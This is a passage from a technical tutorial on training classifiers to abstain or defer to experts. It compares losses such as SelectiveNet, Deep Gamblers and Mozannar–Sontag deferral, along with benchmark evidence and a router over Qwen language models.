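The most direct approach is to write down the quantity that Chow's rule minimizes and train on it. Let the selector produce a score $s(x)$, and let the system answer when the score is positive. With an abstention cost of $c$, the loss on one example is

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[s(x)>0]+c\;\mathbb{1}[s(x)\le 0],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent can't minimize this directly, because the loss changes only in jumps. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed smooth surrogates for two classes in 2016, and Mao and colleagues extended them to any number of classes under the name "predictor-rejector" losses. One version is

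$$\ell(x,y)\,e^{s(x)}+\kappa\,e^{-s(x)},$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary loss for the predictor and $\kappa$ is a constant that represents the abstention cost. A high prediction loss makes a positive score expensive, and the second term makes a negative score expensive. If the expected prediction loss on an input is $\bar\ell$, the sum is lowest at $s=\tfrac12\log(\kappa/\bar\ell)$, so the selector answers when $\bar\ell<\kappa$.

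This surrogate is consistent if $\bar\ell<\kappa$ holds on exactly the inputs that Chow's rule would answer. With two classes, the exponential loss used in boosting meets this condition. Its lowest expected value is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of the likelier label, so the developer can set $\kappa=2\sqrt{c(1-c)}$. For $c=0.2$ that gives $\kappa=0.8$, and the selector answers when $p$ exceeds 0.8, which matches Chow's rule.

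The match no longer holds with three classes. The table compares two inputs at an abstention penalty of 0.45, where the system should answer the first and abstain on the second.

| Label probabilities | Chance of error | Lowest expected exponential loss | Lowest expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The first input is safer but has the higher loss, because both losses depend on how the remaining probability is spread as well as how much there is. No value of $\kappa$ would lead to accepting the first and refusing the second. More generally, according to *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), the derivatives would have to meet contradictory conditions for the surrogate's best predictor and selector to agree with those of the true abstention loss.

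Mao and colleagues show that some other losses qualify, among them the multi-class hinge loss. Another simple choice is $1-q_y$, where $q_y$ is the probability that the network gives the right label. Its lowest expected value equals the chance of error, so $\kappa=c$ works. But this loss has almost no gradient on examples the network gets badly wrong, so training is slow. The developer can also train the predictor first with cross-entropy, freeze it, and train the selector with $\ell$ set to 1 for an actual error and 0 for a correct answer. That restores the match for any number of classes, but the selector needs enough mistakes to learn from, and a large network makes few on its own training data.

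SelectiveNet replaces the abstention cost with a coverage target. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built a network whose shared layers feed three outputs, or heads: one predicts the label, one produces a selection score $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary head also predicts the label but takes part only in training. The loss for the first two is

$$\hat R+\lambda\,\max(0,\;\phi_0-\hat\phi)^2,\qquad \hat R=\frac{\sum_i g_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i g_i},$$

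where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy on example $i$, $\phi_0$ is the target coverage, and $\hat\phi$ is the average of the $g_i$. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32.

The derivative of $\hat R$ with respect to $g_i$ is $(\ell_i-\hat R)/\sum_j g_j$. Training therefore raises the selection scores of examples whose loss is below the current selective risk and lowers the scores of those above it. If $\hat R$ is 0.3, an easy image with a loss of 0.05 moves towards acceptance and an ambiguous one with a loss of 0.9 moves towards refusal. Without the second term, the selector would keep shrinking the accepted set, because dropping the hardest remaining example always lowers the average loss. The second term prevents this by penalising coverage below the target. At a coverage of 0.6 and a target of 0.8, it adds $32\times0.2^2=1.28$ to the loss.

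The auxiliary head trains on all the examples with an ordinary loss, which counts for half of the total loss. Without this head, the network would focus on an arbitrary subset of the training set before it had learned useful features, and would overfit to that subset.

After training, the developer still has to set a threshold on the selection score. A network trained for 70% coverage of CIFAR-10 answered 77% of the test images with the default threshold of 0.5. The developer also has to train a separate network for each coverage level.

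The argument for this design is that a model that may skip some inputs can use its capacity for the others. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare it to a student who only has to answer five of ten exam questions and so studies only the five easiest topics. The comparison is convincing for a model with limited capacity, but less so for a large network with enough capacity for all the inputs.

Training also differs from use in that an example with a selection score of 0.4 counts 40% as much as one with a score of 1, while the finished system either answers or abstains. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) addresses this by making yes-or-no selections during training, with a sampling technique that still lets gradients through.

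### Giving abstention its own output

Other designs add an "abstain" output to the classifier, with probability $q_a$. No training example has this label, so the loss must be defined so that raising $q_a$ can lower it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, took theirs from betting on horses. A gambler splits a stake among the horses and may keep some of it back. Money on the winner pays $o$ times the bet, money on the losers is gone, and the reserve keeps its value. With labels for horses, the loss is

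$$-\log\left(q_y+\frac{q_a}{o}\right).$$

The payoff $o$ is the control parameter. A high payoff encourages betting, and a low one encourages holding back.

Suppose that a cheque reader sees a clear character, which is a 4 with probability 0.95 and otherwise a 9, and a smeared one, for which the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier label and $o$ is between 1 and 2, the outputs with the lowest expected loss are

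$$q_{\text{top}}=\frac{op-1}{o-1},\qquad q_a=\frac{o(1-p)}{o-1}\qquad\text{when } p>\frac1o,$$

with everything on "abstain" when $p$ is lower. The table uses a payoff of 1.5 and adds an intermediate case.

| $p$ | Output for the likelier label | Output for "abstain" | Loss with no abstaining | Loss with everything on "abstain" | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
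| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

For the clear character, the network's best strategy is to bet most of its probability on "4" and keep a small reserve. For the smeared one, any bet has a negative expected return because $1.5\times0.60$ is less than 1, so all the probability moves to "abstain".

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives one rule for turning the outputs into a decision, which is to answer when $o$ times the highest label output exceeds $q_a$. With a payoff of 1.5 and ideal outputs, the network answers when $p$ is above 0.8, which is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 0.2. Liu and colleagues instead use validation data to set a threshold on $q_a$, so one network can serve every coverage level.

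For payoffs up to 2, the ideal $q_a$ is just $1-p$ rescaled, until it reaches its maximum. A perfectly trained network would thus rank inputs in the same order as an ordinary classifier's softmax response, and the loss would offer no advantage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best abstention score for given probabilities can be calculated without training, and argue that the benefit lies in the features the network learns. The loss on an example can't exceed $-\log(q_a/o)$, so training puts less pressure on the network to fit examples it can't classify well. When they applied softmax response to a network trained with their loss on handwritten digits, this method rejected almost the same images as the abstain output did.

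If the payoff $o$ is above 2, the ideal network never abstains on a character that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 and can't be anything else, even though it will be wrong half the time. Betting half on each returns $o/2$ for certain, which is more than the reserve would keep. The best single model on CIFAR-10 had a payoff of 2.2, so the ideal solution to the betting problem probably doesn't explain why that model was good at abstaining.

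The Deep Abstaining Classifier puts an explicit penalty on abstention. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, use the loss

$$(1-q_a)\left(-\log\frac{q_y}{1-q_a}\right)+\alpha\log\frac{1}{1-q_a}.$$

The first part is the cross-entropy among the real labels, weighted less as the network abstains more, and the second is the penalty. If the expected cross-entropy among the labels is $H$, the loss is lowest at $q_a=1-\alpha/H$ when $H$ exceeds $\alpha$, and at $q_a=0$ otherwise. With $\alpha=0.4$, the best $q_a$ is 0 for the clear character ($H=0.20$) and 0.41 for the smeared one ($H=0.67$). But $H$ is a cross-entropy, so with three or more labels, minimizing this loss can also make the network abstain more on the safer of two inputs.

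This design was mainly meant to find unreliable training labels. In one test, the researchers smudged 10% of the images in STL-10, a small photograph collection, and gave those images random labels. The network learned to abstain on smudged test images and on almost nothing else. Even so, its risk-coverage curve closely followed that of an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. The clear improvement came from deleting the training images on which the network abstained and training an ordinary classifier on the rest.

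Self-adaptive training changes the targets instead of setting a price. It keeps a running average for each training example, which starts at the given label and gradually absorbs the network's own predictions. If $t_y$ is the average's current value for the given label, the loss is

$$-t_y\log q_y-(1-t_y)\log q_a.$$

If the network has learned to predict the clear character's label, $t_y$ might be 0.95, and the abstain output's target is then 0.05. If the probability it assigns to the smeared character's label has averaged 0.60, the target for abstaining is 0.40. The target for each example thus depends on the network's past predictions for that example. The control parameters are the epoch at which averaging starts and the weight $\gamma$ given to the old average at each update.

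### Abstaining on everything or on nothing

All of these losses can go wrong in two opposite ways, and each design has its own protection.

| Loss | Control parameter | Abstains on everything if | Never abstains if | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor-rejector | abstention cost $c$ | $c$ is 0 and nothing is certain | $c$ is at least $1-1/K$ | a realistic cost |
| SelectiveNet | target coverage $\phi_0$ | the coverage penalty is too weak | the target is 1 and strictly enforced | penalty, auxiliary head, new threshold after training |
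| Deep Gamblers | payoff $o$ | $o$ is below 1, or too low early in training | $o$ is above the number of labels | start with cross-entropy |
| Deep Abstaining Classifier | penalty $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ is near 0 | $\alpha$ is very large | start with cross-entropy, then raise $\alpha$ |
| Self-adaptive training | start epoch and weight $\gamma$ | targets follow an untrained network | targets stay at the given labels | late start or slow averaging |

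The risk that a network will abstain on every input is greatest early in training. An untrained network with ten labels gives each a probability of about 0.1, so betting evenly across them loses money at any payoff below 10, and abstaining is the best policy. But the network can't easily stop abstaining later, because the gradient that reaches a label's score is proportional to that label's probability. Once $q_a$ is close to 1, the label probabilities are close to 0 and the network almost stops learning about labels.

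Liu and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, where every network trained with a payoff below 6.3 came to abstain on every input. They fixed this by training with cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs and then switching to the betting loss. This made low payoffs usable, and low payoffs gave the best results. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, 50 epochs of cross-entropy were enough.

The Deep Abstaining Classifier adjusts its penalty as training goes on:

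1. For the first epochs (20 in the smudge test), train without abstention, and keep a moving average of the cross-entropy.
2. Set $\alpha$ to a small fraction of that average, 1/64 in the smudge test. The network then abstains on all but the easiest examples.
3. Raise $\alpha$ by the same amount each epoch until it reaches its final value. The network takes examples back as it learns them.

In the smudge test, abstention on the training set settled at about 10%, the share of smudged images. But when the researchers lowered the learning rate again at epoch 160, the network began to memorize the random labels. Once a network has memorized an example, $H$ is close to zero and no positive penalty is low enough to make abstaining worthwhile, so the network drifts towards never abstaining. The researchers therefore used the network from the epoch with the best validation results.

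*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes self-adaptive training as starting late so that the network learns the ordinary task first. The settings in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) include no delay, and averaging starts at epoch 0 with $\gamma=0.99$. The average changes slowly, which has a similar effect. With one update per epoch, the given label still makes up half of the target after 69 epochs.

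### Whether the special losses help

The papers that introduced these methods report steady progress on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of errors among the answered images.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |

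These figures are less conclusive than they look. Each later paper, including *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), the source of the last column, copied the results for competing methods instead of running those methods again. The differences are also small. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% and softmax response 1.05%, or about 69 and 84 errors on the 8,000 answered images. The last two methods also make fewer errors at 100% coverage, where the model never abstains, so at least some of their advantage comes from being better classifiers.

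Feng and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 by separating the effect of the training loss from that of the selection mechanism. They trained networks with the special losses, then ignored the selection head or abstain output and ranked the inputs by softmax response. This improved the results, although it should have made them worse if the selection mechanism were the source of the gains. They concluded that the best selector comes from the classifier itself, and that the special losses help by training a better classifier. They also added a loss term that affects the entropy of the predictions, partly to stop the network from overfitting to easy examples.

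Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated the swap while testing a method of their own. They argue that SelectiveNet's selection head learns from the wrong signal. It looks for training examples with a high loss, but a large network ends up with a low loss on nearly all of them, including those of a kind it will get wrong later. Their SYNC loss adds a term to SelectiveNet's that ties the selection score to the softmax response:

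$$\mu\left(g(x)-\big(\max_k q_k(x)\big)^{\gamma}\right)^2.$$

Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the tie, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the target falls as confidence drops. The term acts on both heads, pulling the selection score and the confidence towards each other. The table shows error percentages at 50% coverage, first with each method's own selector and then with softmax response instead.

| Data | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | SYNC |
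|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10.38 → 4.18 | 13.54 → 4.40 | 3.96 → 3.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.51 → 4.51 | 18.85 → 6.17 | 3.25 → 5.60 |
| Stanford Cars | 15.53 → 15.43 | 21.76 → 14.42 | 15.26 → 15.17 |

For the two older methods, softmax response was better on all three data sets, often by a wide margin, which supports Feng and colleagues. On ImageNet-100, the abstain output of Deep Gamblers was nearly useless because the error rate was about 19% whether the network answered 90% or 20% of the images.

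SYNC on ImageNet-100 is the exception, where the trained selector clearly beat softmax response. The selector may have detected signs of error that the confidence doesn't reflect, although at 10% coverage SelectiveNet with softmax response again had the lowest error rate there, 0.20%. SYNC's results also depend on its settings. On CIFAR-100 at 70% coverage, its own selector had an error rate of 9.31% with $\gamma=0.5$ and 14.04% with $\gamma=2.5$. Tying the selection score to the softmax response may not fully solve the problem that motivated it, because a network that has memorized its training examples is confident about nearly all of them too.

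Mishra and colleagues leave out the most important comparison, which is with an ordinary classifier that uses a softmax threshold at lower coverage. They report the ordinary classifier only at full coverage, where its error rate on CIFAR-100 was 22.27%, compared with 21.22% for SYNC. Their results therefore can't establish that any of the three losses beats this baseline.

Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) made that comparison, and on a much larger scale, in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They ran 18 methods on 44 data sets, 20 of images and 24 of tables, at seven coverage levels from 70% to 99%. The methods included SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers, self-adaptive training, the versions Feng and colleagues proposed, and several ways of training a selector after the classifier. On each data set, all methods used the same kind of network and the same procedure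 for tuning settings. To compare results across tasks, they divided each method's selective error rate by the error rate of a model that always predicts the most common class. The table shows this ratio for methods at the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% | More classes, 99% | More classes, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
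| Single network with softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Deep Gamblers | 0.615 | 0.564 | not in the bottom two | not in the bottom two |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble averages the softmax response of several networks trained from different starting points. It ranked first at every coverage level, and the plain softmax threshold had the second-lowest average error. REG trains a classifier on half of the data and uses the other half to learn where that classifier goes wrong. On tasks with more than two classes, its error rate relative to the simple model didn't improve when it abstained on 30% of the inputs. Halving the data may explain some of this, but the result still counts against training a separate selector.

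Between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best one, depending on the coverage and the type of task, so the ranking doesn't prove, for instance, that a softmax threshold is better than self-adaptive training. The benchmark does show that the gains reported on CIFAR-10 don't carry over reliably to other data. SelectiveNet may have been at some disadvantage, because the researchers tuned its settings at only three of the seven coverage levels to save computing time.

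The special losses also didn't treat classes more evenly. On seven data sets with a rare class, Pugnana and colleagues compared that class's share of the answered inputs with its share of all inputs. At 70% coverage, the first share was 0.38 times the second for SelectiveNet and 0.41 times for Deep Gamblers, the two lowest ratios of any method. Most of the other methods also answered too few inputs from the rare class, but the shortfall was smaller.

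### When a special loss is worth using

A developer who needs a classifier to abstain should start with plain cross-entropy and a softmax threshold, and use any spare computing time for an ensemble. A special loss is more useful when this baseline isn't available or its confidence is known to miss something. In regression, for example, the model predicts a number, so it has no softmax response. SelectiveNet works there with only a change of loss and needs one pass through the network, whereas the alternatives need an ensemble or many passes with random units switched off. A predictor-rejector loss can also handle an abstention cost that varies by input, though calibrated probabilities and Chow's rule can do the same if the costs are known when the model is used.

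A trained selector should also have an advantage when errors come from a visible cause that doesn't lower the model's confidence. The smudge test looked like such a case, but the special loss still did no better than a threshold. A developer who suspects such a cause may gain more by using the abstaining network to find bad training data, as Thulasidasan and colleagues did.

The special loss justifies its extra complexity only if it outperforms the baseline in a fair comparison on the developer's own data. The baseline should have the same architecture and tuning effort, and no label smoothing unless the developer corrects for it. The developer should set both networks' thresholds on the same held-out inputs and compare them over several training runs at the coverage the application will use. The comparison should also include the specially trained network with softmax response as its selector.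 If softmax response works as well as the selection head, the developer can keep the improved classifier and drop the head.

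## Training a model to defer to a person or another model

When a model defers, the expert that takes over (a person or another model) may also be wrong. Training therefore has to account for the expert's errors as well as the model's. The losses in the previous section instead apply a known penalty for abstaining.

### The rule and the data it needs

As with characters C and E in the first section, the system should defer when that has the lower expected cost. With $p$ as the model's chance of being right on the input, $e$ as the expert's and $f$ as the fee for asking, this means

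$$e-f>p.$$

An expert who is right 95% of the time overall may be right on 99% of one kind of image and 60% of another. The deferral rule uses the expert's accuracy on the kind of image it is given.

To learn this rule, a system needs the expert's decision on each training example, as well as the input and the true label. The model's own confidence isn't enough, because it carries no information about the expert. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, by Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, notes this weakness in systems that pass low-confidence inputs to the next model in a chain. A human expert may also know things the model can't see, such as a patient's history, so the model has to learn from the input alone where that knowledge tends to help.

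The costs also have to be on a common scale. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the expert's cost as $\alpha$ for an error plus a fee $\beta$, and assumes that the total is at most 1. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) meets this limit by dividing the expert's cost by $\alpha+\beta$, but leaves the cost of the model's errors at 1, which favours deferral. With $\alpha=1$, a fee of 0.5 and an expert who is right 95% of the time, the expected cost of deferring is 0.55, but the rescaled cost is 0.37. A model with a 40% chance of error would then defer, although the expected cost of answering is only 0.4. Dividing the model's costs by $\alpha+\beta$ as well avoids the problem.

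### The loss of Mozannar and Sontag

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier. If $q_y$ is the probability that the network gives the true label $y$, $q_d$ the probability that it gives "defer", and $m$ the expert's decision, the loss is

$$-\log q_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_d.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy and applies to every example. The second rewards probability on "defer", but only when the expert was right. If the expert was wrong, the network trains as an ordinary classifier, and raising $q_y$ takes probability away from "defer". If the expert was right, the two terms compete, because the true label and "defer" can't both have probability 1. The loss depends only on whether the expert was right, so the training data needn't record which wrong label the expert chose.

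Averaged over many similar inputs, the loss is lowest when the outputs are

$$q_{\text{top}}=\frac{p}{1+e},\qquad q_d=\frac{e}{1+e}.$$

Both outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" has the higher output exactly when $e>p$. This is the right rule when asking carries no penalty, so the loss is consistent.

Suppose the model's best label has a probability of 0.90 and the expert is right 95% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.90/1.95, or about 0.46, for the label and 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49, for "defer". The other labels share the remaining 0.05. The system should defer, but the two outputs differ by only about 0.03, so a small error in the learned outputs can reverse the decision. If the model answered instead, the chance of error would double from 5% to 10%.

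The outputs also give an unreliable estimate of the expert's accuracy. Solving for $e$ gives $q_d/(1-q_d)$, which is 0.95 at the ideal output. If the network puts 0.52 on "defer" instead of 0.49, the estimate is 1.08, which can't be a probability.

A strong expert also reverses the imbalance found in most tool-use data. If the expert is right on 95% of the training examples, "defer" is a target on 95% of them, while each of ten equally common labels is a target on only 10%. A network that ignored its input would assign a probability of 0.49 to "defer" and 0.05 to each label, so it would always defer. Networks probably behave similarly early in training, by the argument from frequency in the second section.

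Mozannar and Sontag therefore include an optional weight $\alpha$ on the first term for examples that the expert gets right. A value below 1 shifts training toward the examples the expert gets wrong, but it also changes the decision rule. If the expert's chance of being right doesn't depend on the true label, the network defers when $e>p\,(1-e+\alpha e)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, a model that is right 90% of the time would defer to an expert who is right 70% of the time. The weight is thus a setting to tune on validation data, and consistency is guaranteed only at $\alpha=1$.

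### Why train the two parts together

A developer could instead train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict the probability that the expert will be right, and compare that probability with the classifier's confidence. With enough data and flexible models, this also leads to the optimal rule. But a classifier with limited capacity may use it on inputs that the expert would handle anyway.

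Mozannar and Sontag tested this with linear models on data from two groups. The expert used the best possible rule for one group, so the classifier only needed to learn the other. Over 200 trials, their loss with $\alpha=0$ gave a system accuracy 6.4 percentage points higher than separate training, and about the same as a method that was given each example's group. With larger values of $\alpha$, it did no better than separate training, because the linear classifier was still being fitted to both groups.

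The advantage was smaller with neural networks. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, joint training was about one percentage point better on average. The gap grew when data were scarce, probably in part because separate training has to fit two networks to the same few images. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, joint training reached 70.1% and separate training 62.3%.

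On a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, separate and joint training were about equally accurate. Mozannar and Sontag also measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. With separate training, the difference was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.45 for the two together. Joint training didn't significantly reduce the combined system's difference. A developer therefore has to check the combined system's errors, because they can't be predicted from the errors of either part.

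Joint training can also fail completely with the wrong loss. Mozannar and Sontag tried an earlier loss that weights the classifier's cross-entropy and the expert's error by the probability of choosing each. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with this loss learned never to defer. As the network fitted its training images, the classifier's loss fell towards zero while the expert's error stayed the same, so the classifier looked like the better choice for every input.

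### How a fee can spoil the classifier

A penalty for deferring to the expert doesn't change which classifier is best, only how often the system should defer. But Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that training with such a penalty can make the classifier worse. When they trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as its expert, the small network's accuracy fell significantly as the penalty rose, even on the training images.

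The cause is a side effect of how the loss handles costs. It needs non-negative weights, so it turns each cost into a reward by subtracting it from the highest possible cost, which is $1+f$. A wrong label costs 1 and so earns a reward of $f$, which means that the network trains towards every wrong label a little. This is label smoothing, which also harmed the confidence ranking in the experiments of Xia and colleagues. With $K$ labels, the ideal outputs are

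$$q_k=\frac{p_k+f}{1+e+Kf},\qquad q_d=\frac{e}{1+e+Kf},$$

where $p_k$ is the true probability of label $k$. The table uses the earlier input, now with 100 labels and the remaining probability of 0.10 spread evenly over the 99 others.

| Output | No fee | Fee of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best label | 0.46 | 0.084 |
| Each other label | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |
| "Defer" | 0.49 | 0.079 |
| Right decision | defer | answer |

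The highest output is still the right one in both columns, so the loss remains consistent. But the best label's lead over a typical wrong label has fallen from about 890 to 1 to about 10 to 1. With limited data, a network can easily confuse the two. (The table uses the version of the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues analysed. The original formulation smooths the labels only on examples that the expert gets wrong.)

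### Remedies for underfitting

Verma and Nalisnick proposed a one-versus-all loss in 2022. It trains a separate yes-or-no output for each label and another for whether the expert is right, so the outputs don't have to sum to 1. On the earlier input, the ideal outputs are 0.90 for the label and 0.95 for "defer", and the 0.95 is a usable estimate of the expert's accuracy. However, Narasimhan and colleagues showed that extending this loss to cover a fee brings back the label smoothing, and that its label probabilities may be poor when there are many labels.

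The proposed remedies keep the fee out of the classifier's training. In threshold correction, the developer trains a network once with no fee, using ordinary cross-entropy for the labels and a binary loss for whether the expert is right. The system then applies the rule $e-f>p$ to the two estimates. If the fee changes, the developer updates $f$ without retraining.

The alternative is to freeze the trained classifier and fit only a deferral score $r$, with the loss

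$$c_{\text{model}}\,\log(1+e^{-r})+c_{\text{expert}}\,\log(1+e^{r}),$$

where $c_{\text{model}}$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $c_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's error plus the fee. (Here, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms.) A costly mistake by the classifier pushes $r$ up, towards deferring, and a costly expert pushes it down. The ideal probability of deferring is the model's expected cost divided by the sum of the two expected costs. On the earlier input it is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, without a fee, and 0.10/0.25, or 0.40, with a fee of 0.10. Both are much further from the cut-off of 0.5 than the margin of 0.03 in the joint loss.

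Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with experts trained on only some of the classes, such as dogs. Both methods were more accurate than the joint losses at most deferral rates, especially when the system deferred rarely. When the fee for deferring was high, the joint losses did worse than an ordinary classifier that never deferred. Threshold correction was slightly better than the trained score on these image tasks, but worse on artificial data where a linear classifier couldn't estimate the probabilities well. A plain confidence threshold did badly when the system deferred often to a specialist, because it also deferred on inputs outside the specialist's classes. It was competitive when the expert was a larger model that was accurate on all classes.

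Other researchers have looked for better joint losses. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows how to turn any consistent multi-class loss into a consistent deferral loss, including Mozannar and Sontag's. But consistency assumes a model that can represent any function. A more demanding guarantee for limited models is that training finds an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule whenever the model can represent one. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the usual cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses lack this guarantee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* proposes losses intended to provide both this guarantee and consistency. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) addresses underfitting with a consistent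 loss that avoids the unwanted smoothing.

### Underfitting with several experts

With several experts, the classifier can underfit even when deferring carries no penalty. The natural extension of the joint loss has one "defer" output per expert and adds a term for each expert who was right. If the most likely label for an input has probability $p$, and the experts' accuracies on that input sum to $A$, the ideal output for that label is $p/(1+A)$. With one expert who is right 95% of the time, the labels together receive 51% of the output probability. With five such experts, they receive 17%, and most of the training signal goes to the "defer" outputs.

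Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, demonstrated the effect on ImageNet. They added simulated dog experts one at a time, each 85% accurate on its own five breeds, 75% accurate on other dogs and at chance level on everything else. Both the classifier and the whole system became less accurate as the number of experts grew, even though an ideal system can only gain from a larger choice of experts.

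Their remedy, called PiCCE, keeps at most one "defer" term per example, so the labels always keep at least half of the total weight. Among the experts who were right on the example, it picks the one the network currently scores highest. If it could also pick experts who were wrong, the loss would jump whenever the top score passed from a correct expert to an incorrect one, and gradient descent works poorly with jumps. Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is consistent, and report that it improved performance with both simulated and real experts.

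### When one expert is usually best

In two-stage deferral, the classifier and the experts already exist and stay fixed. A separate network, called a router, is trained to pick one of them for each input. Because training the router doesn't change the models, it can't make any of them underfit. But if one expert is the best choice for most inputs, the router may learn to pick that expert every time.

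*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents MILD, a method for settings where some experts are the best choice much more often than others. Balancing the class labels doesn't solve this problem, because the best expert may not depend on the label. For example, the right answers to a set of multiple-choice questions could be spread evenly over A, B, C and D while one language model is the best choice for 80% of the questions.

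MILD first turns routing into a classification problem with experts as the classes. Each expert's reward on an example is the sum of the other experts' costs, so a cheap and accurate expert gets a high reward. Suppose three models have expected costs of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on some type of question. Their rewards are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Dividing these by their total, 1.6, gives target probabilities of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.44, and the total becomes the input's weight in the loss. Minimizing this weighted classification error is equivalent to minimizing the original routing cost.

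The imbalance among experts is now a class imbalance, so margins can address it. If $s_k$ is the router's score for expert $k$, $r_k$ the reward and $\rho_k$ the margin, the loss on one example is

$$\sum_k r_k\log\sum_j\exp\left(\frac{s_j-s_k}{\rho_k}\right).$$

A larger $\rho_k$ means that expert $k$ needs a bigger lead in score for the same loss. As in *Balancing the Scales*, the theory suggests margins proportional to the cube root of the number of examples, here the number that belong to each expert. An expert with eight times as many examples as another gets twice the margin. The developer starts from these values and tunes the margins on validation data.

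Cortes and colleagues state that the loss is consistent for any positive margins, but a two-expert example with unequal margins contradicts this. With margins of 2 and 1, a fully flexible router that minimizes the loss picks the dominant expert only when that expert's target probability exceeds 2/3, so at 0.6 it picks the worse expert. Unequal margins shift the decision threshold, as with the class margins described earlier, so any benefit has to come from helping a limited router learn when to pick the rarer experts.

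The main comparison is with TDEF, a two-stage method that Mao and colleagues published in 2023. In the image tests, each expert specialized in some of the classes. Some experts were simulated and were perfect on their own classes but guessed on the rest. Others were networks trained mostly on their own classes. The table shows some of the results, averaged over five runs, when only errors counted.

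| Experts' shares of the classes | Data | Error, TDEF | Error, MILD | Sent to the smallest specialist, TDEF | MILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10, simulated | CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 4.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 70/20/10, simulated | Tiny ImageNet | 34.9% | 33.7% | 0.04% | 10.1% |
| 70/20/10, trained | CIFAR-100 | 43.7% | 42.7% | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| 70/20/10, trained | SVHN | 7.5% | 5.8% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
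| 90/10 | CIFAR-10 | 8.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |

MILD had the lower loss in all 42 comparisons in the main image tests, though often by only a point or two. The gains were much larger in the 90/10 tests, where TDEF sent nearly everything to the dominant expert, but those tests are hard to interpret. Cortes and colleagues describe the experts as trained networks, yet MILD's error rate on CIFAR-100 was only 1.9%, compared with 42.7% for trained experts in the milder setup. The 90/10 experts must have been almost perfect on their own classes.

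The researchers also routed high-school mathematics and world history questions from the MMLU benchmark among three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 language models, with 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. They trained a small router on 4,000 of these questions. In one setting only errors counted, and in the other the models also had fees of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1. "Ideal" is the share of questions for which each model was the best choice.

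| Setting | Router | Loss | 7B | 1.5B | 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | ideal | | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Errors only | TDEF | 0.438 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Errors only | MILD | 0.425 | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Errors and fees | ideal | | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| Errors and fees | TDEF | 0.928 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Errors and fees | MILD | 0.813 | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% |

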